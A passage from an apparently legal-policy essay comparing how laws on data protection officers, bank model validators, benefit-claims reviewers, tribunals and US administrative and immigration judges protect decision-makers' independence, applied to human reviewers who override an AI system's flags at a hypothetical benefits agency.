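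For 15 years, the main US standard for model validators at banks was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get the bank to make changes. The Federal Reserve wrote in the covering letter that this depended on "incentives, competence, and influence". A validator who understood a model but would lose a bonus by criticising it lacked the incentive.

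Bank regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the term "effective challenge" but now says the people who provide it need appropriate expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and enough standing and influence in the organisation to bring about change. The definition now mentions independence expressly but no longer lists incentives. Elsewhere, the guidance notes that developers and validators may have conflicting incentives and recommends clear responsibilities.

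The new text also says that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk management. This is partly right, since a separate department can still do poor work. But an examiner can check who a validator reports to more easily than how rigorous the review was, and moving the validator out of the lending department would remove an obvious source of pressure.

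The guidance does not stop a bank from dismissing, transferring or instructing a validator. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), it sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a violation of law. A bank that silenced its validators could therefore face action if serious problems followed, but the validators would gain no legal claim of their own.

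The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers traditional statistical models and some AI, but excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The regulators said they planned to ask for information on banks' use of both, but had not yet done so when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* in July 2026. A bank that used a generative system to assess loan applications would have to decide for itself how much independence to give the people who test it.

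Other Federal Reserve guidance says that incentive pay at banks should be "compatible with effective controls and risk-management". A bonus for approving models would fit badly with this principle, but the principle is much less specific than the rule on benefit claims.

### Which pressures each law covers

The table compares the four roles. "Limited" means that the law covers only some forms of the pressure, or that the role's protection depends on interpretation.

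| Role | Instructions | Dismissal | Reassignment | Pay linked to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection officer | Forbidden in the officer's tasks | Forbidden for performing the tasks | Forbidden for performing the tasks | Limited: a pay cut for performing the tasks is a penalty |
| Benefit-claims reviewer | Allowed, including on how to read the plan | Forbidden if based on likelihood of supporting denials | Limited: probably a "similar matter" | Forbidden if it rewards denials |
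| Aircraft safety staff | Limited: blatant improper pressure is forbidden | Limited: threats are forbidden | Limited: threats and conflicting duties are forbidden | Not mentioned |
| Bank model validator | Guidance only: "sufficient independence" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Guidance only: pay compatible with effective controls |

Data protection officers have the broadest protection and bank validators have the weakest. The benefit-claims rule is the most precise about pay and is the only one of the four that expressly covers hiring.

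### What would suit reviewers of AI decisions

The CJEU's reading of "dismissed or penalised" would help reviewers most, because it protects the role as well as the employment contract. Under a similar rule, reviewer A could challenge the move to other work without first showing a loss of pay or status. A would still need to prove that the overrides were the reason for the move, unless the law put the burden of proof on the employer, as the Brussels court did.

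The benefit-claims rule would add limits on promotion and hiring, which a deployer could otherwise still use to favour compliant reviewers. The duty to supervise contractors is also useful because deployers can outsource their reviewers. For AI decisions, the rule should address pressure in either direction by forbidding personnel decisions based on how likely someone is to override the system or uphold its output.

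The aircraft law's treatment of conflicting duties would suit offices where reviewers do several jobs. An employee who must clear a backlog in the morning and check the AI's decisions in the afternoon may rush the checks to meet the backlog target. Personal penalties would also give managers a reason to resist pressure from above. The penalties should apply only to improper pressure on reviewers, because a manager who risked a fine for questioning any override might stop supervising them.

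Reviewers who monitor a system would benefit from the standing that the banking guidance recommends for validators. If A finds the same error in 18 claims, getting the agency to fix the model is more useful than correcting each claim.

X-FAB's rule on conflicting duties also fits these reviewers. A manager who chose the risk score at which the benefits agency flags a claim should not review the resulting flags, because overriding many of them would suggest that the manager had set the score badly. Baum and Laux recommend a separate overseer for a similar reason.

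### Where the comparison breaks down

An organisation may reject its data protection officer's advice, so it loses relatively little by leaving the officer alone. A's 30 overrides take effect without anyone else's agreement and stop the benefits agency from demanding €30,000. The agency therefore has a stronger motive to interfere with A, who may need stronger protection than the officer does.

Reviewers also need more guidance than officers because reviewers change people's benefits, while an officer can take a view of the law that management dislikes without affecting anyone's benefit. A complete ban on instructions, like the one in Article 38(3), would prevent the agency from giving reviewers general rules to apply consistently.

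Reviewers are also harder to protect because there are so many of them. An organisation usually has one data protection officer and must give the regulator that person's contact details, so the regulator can notice when the officer changes. If an agency has 300 reviewers and 30 of them change jobs each year for ordinary reasons, a single punitive transfer would be hard to spot. Giving them all direct access to the highest level of management would also be impractical, but they could share a reporting line outside the department that runs the AI system.

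Aircraft safety staff exercise authority on behalf of the FAA, which has its own reason to object if the manufacturer undermines them. A reviewer at a bank or benefits agency usually exercises only the employer's authority. To create a similar arrangement, a regulator would have to delegate some of its power to reviewers and have enough staff to support them.

Bank validators mostly judge a model rather than its decision about a particular borrower, so their role resembles that of a reviewer who looks for patterns across many outputs. It is a less useful example for a reviewer who must decide today whether one claimant owes €1,000.

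Benefit-claims reviewers are the closest match to people who review AI decisions, because they decide individual claims and appeals that affect their employer's money. Their rule shows that a government can restrict how employers hire, pay and promote such people without turning them into judges. But the people it protects cannot enforce it themselves. Claimants under health plans can often go to an outside reviewer if the internal appeal fails. Many people affected by AI decisions cannot, so a reviewer inside the organisation may be their last practical chance to get a mistake corrected.

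A deployer might ask its data protection officer, whom the law already protects, to review AI decisions. This would probably create a conflict of interests, because the officer must monitor whether the organisation's decisions comply with the GDPR and would be checking their own work. The officer could monitor how the organisation treats its reviewers with less risk of conflict. If reviewers at the benefits agency stopped overriding flags after A's transfer, the officer could tell the agency's head that human intervention was no longer meaningful, and Article 38(3) would forbid the agency from punishing the officer for saying so.

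## What independence requires of a tribunal

The law on tribunals is older and more detailed than the rules for employees who check their own employer. A tribunal is a body outside the ordinary courts with legal power to decide disputes by applying law to facts. Many tribunals hear disputes between a person and the government, and the same government often appoints and pays their members. Courts have therefore had to decide how separate a tribunal must be from the government. They usually judge this by examining the tribunal's arrangements and considering whether a reasonable person would trust them, because proof that a member gave in to pressure seldom exists.

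### Canada's three conditions

The Supreme Court of Canada set out the leading Canadian test for judicial independence on 19 December 1985, in *Walter Valente v. Her Majesty the Queen*. *The Valente Case* (Beaudoin, 2015) explains that judges need security of tenure, financial security, and institutional independence in administrative matters that directly affect their work. An Ontario judge had declined to hear Valente's driving case until a higher court settled whether Ontario's Provincial Court was independent of the provincial government. The Supreme Court held that the Provincial Court was independent.

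In a passage reproduced by the legal research service Alexi, the court said tenure could last until retirement, for a fixed term or for a single task, as long as the government cannot interfere with it "in a discretionary or arbitrary manner". Financial security means that the law establishes a judge's right to a salary and pension, so ministers cannot cut them as a punishment. For institutional independence, a court must itself control which judges hear which cases, when they sit, and the staff who organise this, but it need not control its whole budget.

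A tribunal may have much less independence than the criminal court in *Valente*, as the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Ocean Port Hotel Ltd. v. Liquor Control and Licensing Branch (B.C.)* (2001) shows. An inspector in British Columbia had suspended a hotel's liquor licence for two days, and the Liquor Appeal Board upheld the suspension. The board's members worked part-time on one-year terms, and the provincial cabinet could remove them whenever it liked. The province's Court of Appeal set the suspension aside because the members lacked security of tenure, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling.

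The court held that the legislature decides how independent a tribunal must be, unless the constitution requires otherwise. When a statute is silent or ambiguous, courts generally assume that the legislature wanted an independent decision-maker, but they may not assume this when the statute's wording is clearly to the contrary. The court reasoned that the constitution separates judges from the government, whereas legislatures create tribunals to carry out government policy.

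Heckman and Sossin, two Canadian legal scholars, object that this weakens a right that international human rights law recognises. Their objection is strongest for tribunals that decide what one person owes another, or what the state owes a person. A liquor licence is a privilege that the government manages, so some government influence over the liquor board is easier to defend. In *McKenzie v. Minister of Public Safety and Solicitor General et al* (2006), a case about a tenancy arbitrator, the Supreme Court of British Columbia judge also thought *Ocean Port*'s broad language did not fit tribunals that closely resemble courts.

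### The spectrum in *Bell Canada*

The judge in *McKenzie* relied on the Supreme Court of Canada's *Bell Canada v. Canadian Telephone Employees Assn* (2003), which placed tribunals on a spectrum. It runs from tribunals that mainly develop government policy or supervise how it is carried out, which may need few protections, to tribunals that mainly decide disputes through hearings, which need more independence. A court must consider all of a tribunal's functions before placing it on the spectrum.

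The case began with complaints that Bell paid women less than men for work of equal value. Bell argued that the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal could not hear the complaints fairly, because the Canadian Human Rights Commission could both issue guidelines that bound the tribunal and argue cases before it. Bell also objected that the tribunal's chair could let members finish their cases after their terms expired.

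The court placed the tribunal near the judicial end of the spectrum because it held formal hearings, found facts and did not make policy. It noted that members had fixed terms of up to five years, that their pay did not depend on performance, and that a judge could investigate before the government removed them. The court rejected both of Bell's arguments. The chair had little influence over members who were finishing a last case, since they would not sit on another panel. The guidelines were a form of law, and applying the law does not make a tribunal biased.

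This part of the ruling supports letting a benefits agency give its reviewers general guidance, but the court relied on several checks that an internal memo would lack. The Commission had to publish its guidelines and could not apply them retroactively. It had consulted some 70 organisations, including Bell, on the guidelines that applied to equal pay. From 1998 it could issue guidelines only for a class of cases, not for a particular case. The tribunal had to disregard any guidelines that exceeded the Commission's powers.

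Like the Commission's guidelines in *Bell Canada*, a rule that reviewers must uphold every flag with a risk score above 90 applies to a class of cases. But the guidelines explained how to apply a statute, while this rule dictates reviewers' factual findings, so the two are not equivalent even if the rule is called guidance.

### The European criteria

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people the right to an "independent and impartial tribunal" in disputes over their civil rights and in criminal cases against them. The convention binds the United Kingdom and every EU member state. Oberto, in *Mandatory Norms on Judicial Independence in European and International Law*, regards this article as Europe's most relevant binding rule on the subject.

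The European Court of Human Rights stated its criteria for independence in *Campbell and Fell* (1984), a case about the boards that disciplined prisoners in English jails. The court considers how a tribunal's members are appointed and for how long, what guarantees protect them from outside pressure, and whether the tribunal appears independent. Board members served for three years or less, and no law prevented the Home Secretary from removing them. The court still accepted the boards as independent, partly because ministers in practice asked members to resign only in the most exceptional circumstances.

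A tribunal's practice does not always make up for weak rules. The European court's factsheet, *Independence of the justice system*, describes a Romanian IT manager who sued his employer after it dismissed him in 1999. The court found a violation because the lay judges on the tribunal that heard his case lacked sufficient guarantees of independence.

In *Sramek v. Austria* (1984), a civil servant sat on a land tribunal while his superior represented the government in the same case. Nobody had proved that the superior gave him instructions, but the European Court of Human Rights held that the other side could reasonably doubt his independence. An employee who reviews a decision that their own manager is defending raises the same doubt, whether or not Article 6 covers that employee.

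In *Van de Hurk v. the Netherlands* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights considered a Dutch law that let the government refuse to carry out a tribunal's judgment. The government had never used that power, but the court still found a violation, because a tribunal's decisions must bind the authorities. Under this reasoning, a benefits agency that reserved the right to cancel its reviewers' overrides of AI decisions would compromise their independence even if it never cancelled one.

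### Money and mixed roles in the United States

The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. The Supreme Court has used this guarantee to limit the financial interests of people who decide cases. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor tried people accused of breaking the Prohibition laws and received a fee only when he convicted them. He earned $12 from Tumey's conviction. The court found a due process violation because the arrangement would tempt an average person in the mayor's position to favour conviction, and it did not require proof that the money had influenced him.

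*Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972) extended that reasoning to money that goes to the decision-maker's organisation. This mayor received no fee, but he was responsible for the village's finances, and fines and court charges supplied much of the village's income. The Supreme Court found that this created the same kind of temptation. It also held that the chance of a new trial on appeal did not excuse the unfair first one. A bonus that falls by €20 with each override resembles the fee in *Tumey*, while a manager who approves overrides and must also meet a savings target resembles the mayor in *Ward*.

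The court found no such temptation in *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982). Private insurers processed some Medicare claims for the federal government and chose the officers who heard disputes over them. Claimants argued that these officers would favour the insurers. The court rejected the argument because the government paid both the claims and the officers' salaries, so the insurers saved nothing by refusing a claim. The case therefore offers little support for a company that appoints reviewers and keeps the money when they uphold a refusal.

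American courts are more tolerant of officials who both investigate and decide. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a Wisconsin medical board investigated a doctor and then planned a hearing on whether to suspend his licence. The Supreme Court held that combining these roles is not unconstitutional by itself. It presumed that the board's members were honest, and required anyone challenging them to show special facts that made the risk of bias too high. *Bell Canada* took a similar view of the Commission's overlapping roles. Small agencies would find it hard to work if they had to separate these roles, but the presumption of honesty makes it difficult to object when officials judge their own earlier work.

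### Administrative law judges

US statutes go further than the Constitution for administrative law judges, who hold formal hearings inside federal agencies. The agency employs them and is often a party to the dispute. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Ass'n of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984) describes their main safeguards:

- The agency may dismiss or discipline a judge only for good cause, which a separate board must establish after offering a hearing. (This protection is now under constitutional attack.)
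- The government's central personnel office sets judges' pay without relying on the agency's recommendations or ratings.
- Judges are exempt from the performance appraisals that other civil servants receive, and they get no performance bonuses.
- The agency must assign cases in rotation where possible, and may not give judges duties that conflict with their role.
- Judges may not privately discuss the facts of a case with anyone inside or outside the agency.

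These rules protect judges when they weigh evidence, but not when they disagree with the agency about law or policy. The agency can also review a judge's decision and replace it with its own. The court therefore called their right to decisional independence "qualified".

### Reviewing the judges who granted the most claims

The *Heckler* case tested how closely an agency may supervise such judges. The judges represented by the plaintiffs heard appeals from people whom state agencies had refused disability benefits. In 1980 Congress was concerned that judges were reversing too many refusals and that some reversed far more than others, so it told the government to resume reviewing their decisions on its own initiative. In October 1981 the Social Security Administration began checking every award made by judges who granted at least 70% of claims. This initially covered 106 judges, about 13%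 of the total.

A memo warned judges that the agency would consider "other steps" if their performance did not improve. They took this as a threat of disciplinary proceedings, which could lead to dismissal. One judge testified that he felt compelled to practise "defensive adjudication" to protect himself.

The agency had a reasonable argument for checking awards. Claimants appeal refusals, but nobody appeals an award, so mistaken awards would usually stand. An internal study had also found more errors among the awards of judges with high award rates. But the agency selected judges before it knew how often each was wrong, and it did not check unappealed refusals, although its own lawyers had suggested reviewing some refusals.

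The official in charge, Louis Hays, may also have had a personal interest in lower award rates. His performance plan listed them as an objective, and he received a better rating in a year when the rates fell than in the following year, when they did not. Hays replied that he expected better decisions to reduce awards, and that reducing them was not a separate goal.

Judge Joyce Hens Green found strong evidence that the agency wanted to reduce award rates. She found no evidence that any judge had knowingly given in to the pressure, but thought it might have changed some close decisions. She concluded that the agency's focus on award rates had created "an untenable atmosphere of tension and unfairness" and violated the spirit of the law, if not a specific provision.

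She still dismissed the case. By then the agency had stopped targeting judges by their award rates, and had later replaced individual targeting with a larger national random sample. She considered random sampling a fairer way to improve accuracy. A benefits agency that re-checked every override by reviewer A only because A overrides 30% of flags would repeat the programme's original mistake.

Claimants had more success than the judges in challenging the programme, which shows that an agency can win against its own judges and still lose when the people affected sue. A claimant won in *Barry v. Heckler* (1985), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In *WC v. Bowen* (1987), the Ninth Circuit held that the programme's effect on the impartiality of the Appeals Council, the body that reviewed the judges, was a reason not to reinstate the council's decisions.

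### Production goals and closed cases

Simon Nash, a Social Security judge in Buffalo, had started a similar dispute in 1978. The agency had a backlog of more than 100,000 cases and had introduced monthly production goals, extra reviews of judges' work and a policy on how often they reversed refusals. Nash protested and lost his position as the judge in charge of his office. He later dropped his claim over the demotion but continued to challenge the three policies. The Second Circuit ruled against him on all three in *Simon Nash v. Otis R. Bowen* (1989).

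In ruling on the extra reviews, the court said the agency could study closed ("dead") cases to make future decisions more consistent, but could not interfere in a pending ("live") case except through the normal appeal process. Likewise, a manager at a benefits agency could discuss last month's mistakes with reviewer B, but should not comment on a file that B is still reading.

The production goal was 26 decisions every four weeks, or about six hours per decision at 40 hours a week. The court accepted this as a reasonable goal rather than a fixed quota, and agreed with the trial judge that it did not dictate the content of any decision. It also pointed out that claimants were waiting for their benefits.

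A production goal, such as the benefits agency's target of 60 flags a day, can influence decisions without dictating them. In *Association of Administrative, et al v. Carolyn Colvin* (2015), Social Security judges challenged a higher target that required them to decide at least 500 cases a year, which leaves about four hours for each in a 2,000-hour year. They argued that this encouraged them to award benefits, because refusals took more work. The court of appeals ruled that they had to use the civil service's own procedures for complaints about working conditions. A goal is difficult to distinguish from a quota if people can lose their jobs for missing it. Davidson (2021), in *Social Security judges must resolve 500 to 700 disputes per year*, reports that the agency called its target an "expectation", while judges pointed to disciplinary action against those who missed it.

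The policy on reversals troubled the appeal court in *Nash* most. The court agreed that forcing judges to decide more cases against claimants would be "a clear infringement of decisional independence". But the trial judge had found no direct pressure to maintain a fixed percentage, and the appeal court could overturn that finding only if it was clearly wrong. The agency relied partly on a note in which Hays denied having any goal of reducing reversals. Judge Green had heard the same explanation from Hays and found that the evidence suggested otherwise.

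Both courts therefore agreed on the principle but reached different conclusions about the agency's motives. An agency may explain the law, study closed cases, expect a reasonable amount of work and check a random sample for errors, but it may not press judges to reach a particular result more often. However, an agency can describe almost any pressure on results as an effort to improve accuracy. That explanation is more believable if the agency checks both kinds of decision at random, and less believable if a manager's rating is linked to the results.

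### How these tests compare with a reviewer's needs

The table matches the tribunal rules to the five parts of a reviewer's independence. No single legal system provides everything in the middle column.

| Part of independence | Closest rule for tribunals | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Power to decide | Europe: officials may not set a tribunal's decision aside | US agencies may replace their judges' decisions |
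| Freedom from instructions in a case | Europe: guarantees against outside pressure; US: no interference in live cases | Targets that make one result easier to reach |
| Security of position | Canada: security of tenure; US: removal only for good cause, no conflicting duties | Canadian legislatures may clearly allow removal at will |
| Pay unrelated to outcomes | Canada: financial security; US: no financial temptation, pay set outside the agency | Hopes of a better job elsewhere in the organisation |
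| Control over information and case allocation | Canada: courts assign their own cases; US: rotation, no private discussion of the facts | Software that selects and presents the cases |

The match is closest for tenure and pay, because governments have long used both to influence judges. It is weaker for information and case allocation. Fabri and Langbroek explain in *Is There a Right Judge for Each Case?* that courts must avoid giving cases to judges who have an interest in them or may appear prejudiced. Rotation helps with this, but it only determines who receives a case that has already reached the office.

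At the benefits agency, the model selects which claims are flagged. If it looks only for overpayments, A and B will never see a claimant whom the agency has underpaid, whatever the rota. The agency can also change the threshold for a flag so that reviewers receive fewer doubtful cases, even if the rota stays the same. None of the cases described here concerned software of this kind. A lawyer could argue from *Valente* that a tribunal must control the software that organises its cases, just as a court must control the staff who do that work. But *Valente* was about assigning cases to judges, and giving reviewers control over which claims the agency investigates would be a larger step.

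The American ban on private discussions partly addresses how software presents a case. If reviewers see a risk score that the claimant never sees, the score resembles a private message about the facts from one side. In *Heckler*, officials explained that when the Appeals Council relied on its own medical staff's opinion to reverse a judge, it let the claimant comment and then put the opinion in the record. An agency could do the same with the score and any summary that the software writes. This would not help if the software had left important evidence out of the file, because the claimant and the reviewer might both miss the omission.

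In *Bell Canada*, the court remarked that the tribunal was no more likely to favour the Commission because it supplied the tribunal's guidelines than to favour Bell because it supplied the tribunal's telephone service. Unlike a telephone service, the software that reviewers use can select and shorten the evidence they see from a claimant. An agency could reduce overrides by moving claimants' letters from the first screen to the last, without dismissing, underpaying or instructing any reviewer.

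## Dismissal and non-renewal of people who decide cases

A government that may not tell a judge how to decide a case can still influence the decision if it can easily dismiss the judge afterwards or let the judge's fixed term expire. In the United States, rulings in 2026 have put in doubt Congress's power to protect federal officials who decide cases from dismissal. In Australia, the government did not renew the term of a tribunal member who had ruled against an automated system for finding welfare debts.

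### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Article II of the US Constitution gives "the executive Power" to the President, but in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Supreme Court let Congress restrict the President's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. President Trump removed a commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, although the statute allowed removal only for cause. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three.

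According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so officers who use that power must answer to the President, who must be able to remove them at will. The majority counted holding agency hearings, making binding rules and suing in federal court as uses of executive power. On this view, deciding disputes for an agency is executive work even when it looks like a trial.

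The court did not decide whether Congress may protect inferior officers, officials supervised by higher appointees, from dismissal. It also did not settle the status of "non-Article III courts", which Congress created outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, it upheld the protection of Federal Reserve governors because of the institution's distinct history. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked what would now happen to inferior officers and civil servants, and predicted "chaos" for lower courts.

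The Supreme Court has since declined to review the removal of Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, according to The New Republic's *Supreme Court Gives Trump More Power Over Independent Agencies*. But Wilcox, like Slaughter, helped lead an agency. Most federal officials who decide individual cases are inferior officers or ordinary employees, so their protection from removal depends on other rulings.

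### The test in *Jackler*

Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch were assistant chief immigration judges. Immigration judges decide whether people may stay in the United States, but they work for the Justice Department, not the courts. The department gave Jackler and Jaroch permanent posts in 2023 and dismissed them on 14 February 2025, effective the same day. Under the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, the government may remove such employees only "for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", and must first give them notice and a chance to respond, neither of which Jackler and Jaroch received.

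Both judges appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, the agency that hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. An administrative judge ruled in their favour. The department then argued that Article II lets the Attorney General remove inferior officers at will, whatever the statute says. The Board's two members agreed on 20 March 2026, three months before *Slaughter*. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Jackler and Jaroch Consolidation v. Department of Justice* (2026) asks two questions:

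1. Is the person an inferior officer?
2. If so, does the person have only limited duties, with no policymaking or administrative authority?

The statute still protects employees who are not officers, and inferior officers who have only limited duties and no such authority. Any other inferior officer can be removed at will, and the Board has no power to hear the appeal.

The Board found that immigration judges are inferior officers because they resemble the officials in two Supreme Court cases, *Freytag* (1991) and *Lucia* (2018). Like those officials, immigration judges hold permanent posts, take sworn evidence, issue subpoenas, can punish contempt and decide cases.

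The Board took its second question from *Seila Law* (2020), in which the Supreme Court described the inferior officers whom Congress could protect from dismissal. The Board held that immigration judges have too much authority to qualify, because they use independent judgment, their decisions become final if nobody appeals, and immigration decisions can affect the country's foreign relations. The Board thus treated independent judgment, which helps give people a fair hearing, as a reason Congress could not protect these judges.

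This is the weakest part of the decision. Policymaking usually means setting rules for future cases, and the Board acknowledged that immigration judges cannot set binding precedents. *Brief of Professor Nicholas R. Bednar and Professor Amy J. Wildermuth* (2026) objects that the test leaves no inferior officer with any protection. The objection is strong because a person must have significant authority to be an officer at all, and few people could have enough authority for a yes on the first question and little enough for a yes on the second.

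The Board said that an agency cannot avoid an appeal merely by invoking Article II, because the employee is entitled to a ruling on whether the protection applies. But the Board's reasoning could apply well beyond immigration courts. In Bloomberg Government's *Agency Judges' Job Protections Take Hit in Boost for Trump Power*, an employment lawyer said it will apply to all administrative law judges, who have stronger statutory safeguards than immigration judges. The Board has already relied on it in *Consolidation 11 Terminated DOJ Immigration Judges*, which covers 11 other dismissed judges.

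### How *Jackler* distinguished *Arthrex*

The dismissed judges' best precedent may be *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), which concerned administrative patent judges, who can cancel patents. Nobody else in the executive branch could review their decisions, and the Supreme Court held that inferior officers could not have so much unsupervised power. The appeals court had tried to solve the problem by making the patent judges removable at will. The Supreme Court instead let the director of the patent office review their decisions, and the patent judges kept their protection from dismissal.

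The Board addressed *Arthrex* in a footnote, reasoning that the director can review every decision by a patent judge, whereas review of immigration judges is "limited and conditional". This overstates the difference, because the government can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals when it loses before an immigration judge, and the Attorney General can review that body's decisions. A patent judge's decision also becomes final if the director does not review it.

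In *Quick Take*, written for the advocacy group Justice Connection, Ricketts (2026) argues that *Arthrex* effectively approved civil-service protection for administrative judges of this kind. This slightly overstates the ruling, which was about how officials are appointed. The court did not have to decide when Congress may restrict their dismissal. But *Arthrex* does show that a government can control decisions by reviewing them, even if it can't freely dismiss the people who make them.

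Jackler and Jaroch appealed to the Federal Circuit, the court that hears most appeals from the Board. They asked for all its active judges to hear the case without the usual first hearing before three. Under its rules, the court will almost never grant such a request, and the government opposed this one in Shumate and Aguilar's *Opposition to Petition for Initial Hearing En Banc* (2026). The court granted the request on 17 June in *Jackler v. Department of Justice* (2026) and will hear the case on 10 December 2026.

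The losing side in *Jackler* can ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling. Ricketts hopes the case will reach the Court before *Rogoff v. Trump*, which is moving quickly through the Ninth Circuit and which she considers riskier for the civil service.

### Rulings against the government

In July 2025, the Justice Department dismissed Maurene Comey, a prosecutor who had worked there for nearly ten years, by email, citing Article II of the Constitution. She is the daughter of James Comey, a former FBI director and longstanding opponent of President Trump. On 26 October 2026, Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, rejected the government's Article II argument in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*. He held that her dismissal violated the Civil Service Reform Act, the separation of powers and her right to due process.

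Furman reasoned that the Supreme Court has let Congress restrict the removal of inferior officers for nearly two centuries, and that lower courts must still follow those precedents. He found that *Slaughter* does not apply to inferior officers, according to The Pulse of NH's *Judge rules Trump DOJ 'unlawfully' fired Maurene Comey*. He reinstated Comey retroactively, with back pay up to 20 December 2025, when she accepted another job. The Justice Department says it will appeal.

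Comey believes that the department dismissed her because of her father or her perceived politics. Furman made no finding on this, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Rules Trump DOJ Unlawfully Fired Maurene Comey*. She won without proving a motive because the statute required the government to have a proper reason for dismissing her and to let her respond to it. The same rule would greatly help a reviewer who suspects they were dismissed for overriding AI decisions.

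The ruling does not bind the Federal Circuit, but it makes the government's position in *Jackler* harder to defend. Prosecuting crimes is more clearly executive work than deciding cases after a hearing. If Congress can protect prosecutors from dismissal without cause, it is hard to see why it cannot protect immigration judges.

The most recent ruling concerns Tania Nemer, an immigration judge with weaker rights than Jackler. The department fired her in February 2025, while she was on the bench and still within her two-year probationary period. She sued, alleging discrimination and a violation of her freedom of speech. On 1 December 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan refused to dismiss these claims, Naham (2026) reports in *Trump cannot simply fire 'all recently hired female immigration judges nationwide'*. Sooknanan held that Article II does not let the government violate the First Amendment or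 Title VII, the federal law against discrimination at work, when it removes immigration judges.

The ruling allows Nemer to seek evidence from the government about why she lost her job. She has not yet won, and the ruling does not decide whether Congress may protect permanent immigration judges from dismissal without cause. Under the ruling, an official whom the government can dismiss without giving a reason still has a remedy if the true reason was unlawful. That remedy would rarely help someone dismissed for overriding an AI system. Overriding is part of the job, so under *Garcetti* it would probably not count as protected speech, and discrimination law would apply only if the employer also acted because of sex, race or a similar characteristic.

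Since *Slaughter*, an appeals court has also upheld a limit on removal. A statute bars the government from removing the director of Voice of America, the federally funded broadcaster, without an advisory board's approval. Officials tried to reassign the director, Michael Abramowitz, to a post in North Carolina, and when he declined, they told him he had been removed. In *Abramowitz v. Lake*, decided on 10 November 2026, the D.C. Circuit held that he could stay. RedState's *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit in Voice of America* (2026) reports the court's view that the President keeps enough control because he can remove the board's members, who can remove the director. The conservative site adds that Trump had already dismissed six of the seven members, so nobody was available to approve the removal.

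Abramowitz runs a news organisation, but the court's reasoning could help people who decide cases. The court accepted that a President may control an official through someone else. Immigration judges' superiors can reverse their decisions and, under the 1978 Act, dismiss them for good reason.

### Democratic control and its limits

The government's case rests on democratic accountability. Suppose reviewers at a federal benefits agency repeatedly cancelled debts that the law required the agency to collect. Voters could not remove the reviewers. They could vote against the President, who could fairly reply that Congress had made the reviewers too hard to dismiss. In *Jackler*, the government's personnel office argued that the President needs the power to remove inferior officers at will to ensure that the laws are faithfully executed.

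This argument is strongest when an official sets policy or refuses to apply it, and much weaker when an official carefully decides the facts of one case. Whether a claimant reported a pay rise on time is a question of fact, and the answer does not depend on who is President. The 1978 Act already lets agencies dismiss people for misconduct or poor performance, so removal at will mainly adds the power to dismiss someone without having, or having to prove, a good reason.

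The dismissed judges reply that the Constitution gives this choice to Congress. The Constitution allows Congress to let department heads appoint inferior officers, and in *United States v. Perkins* (1886) the Supreme Court inferred that Congress may also restrict how department heads remove them. *Corrected Opening Brief for Petitioners* (Erbe, Zelinsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that even judges who favoured a strong presidential removal power accepted *Perkins*.

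The government responds that more recent cases have narrowed that rule, and *Seila Law* did describe it narrowly. *Slaughter* gives the government another argument, because the idea that one person holds all executive power has no obvious exception for junior officials. In the lower courts, existing precedent therefore favours the judges, but the Supreme Court's recent decisions have moved towards the government's position.

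Due process is a separate ground for challenging a dismissal. An employee whom the government may dismiss only for cause has a legal interest in the job, which the government may not take away without a fair procedure. Furman accepted this argument for Comey. But the argument works only if the for-cause protection is valid, and in *Jackler* the department argued that the judges were removable at will and so were owed no procedure.

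The person whose case is being decided also has a right to an unbiased decision-maker, regardless of the judge's employment status. The mayor in *Tumey* had a financial reason to convict. A judge who expects to lose their salary for ruling against the government has a larger financial reason to rule for it. A lawyer would still need to show that the threat was real, because American courts presume that officials are honest. No ruling described here holds that due process requires secure tenure for every official who decides cases.

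### Applying the test to a reviewer of AI decisions

Suppose reviewers A and B are permanent employees of a US federal benefits agency, and both have full civil-service rights. When A overrides one of the AI system's flags, the agency drops its demand, and nobody in the agency can reverse A's decision. B can only recommend an override to a supervisor, who decides. The agency dismisses both without giving a reason, and both appeal to the Board.

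The Board would first ask whether A is an inferior officer. A has a permanent post and can make the government give up its claim to money, which suggests significant authority. But A reads files and, unlike the judges in *Lucia*, does not take sworn testimony, issue subpoenas or punish contempt, so A could argue that this is ordinary claims work. The answer is uncertain, though A's final say gives the agency a reasonable argument that A is an officer.

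If A is an officer, A would be at serious risk of losing. The Board would ask whether A has only limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. The immigration judges failed this part of the test because they used independent judgment, made decisions that could become final and worked in an important area of policy. A also uses independent judgment, and A's decisions are always final. A disputed $1,000 debt does not affect foreign relations, but the benefits system matters to millions of people, and the Board did not say how important an area must be. It also held that "some level" of policymaking or administrative authority is enough to remove the protection.

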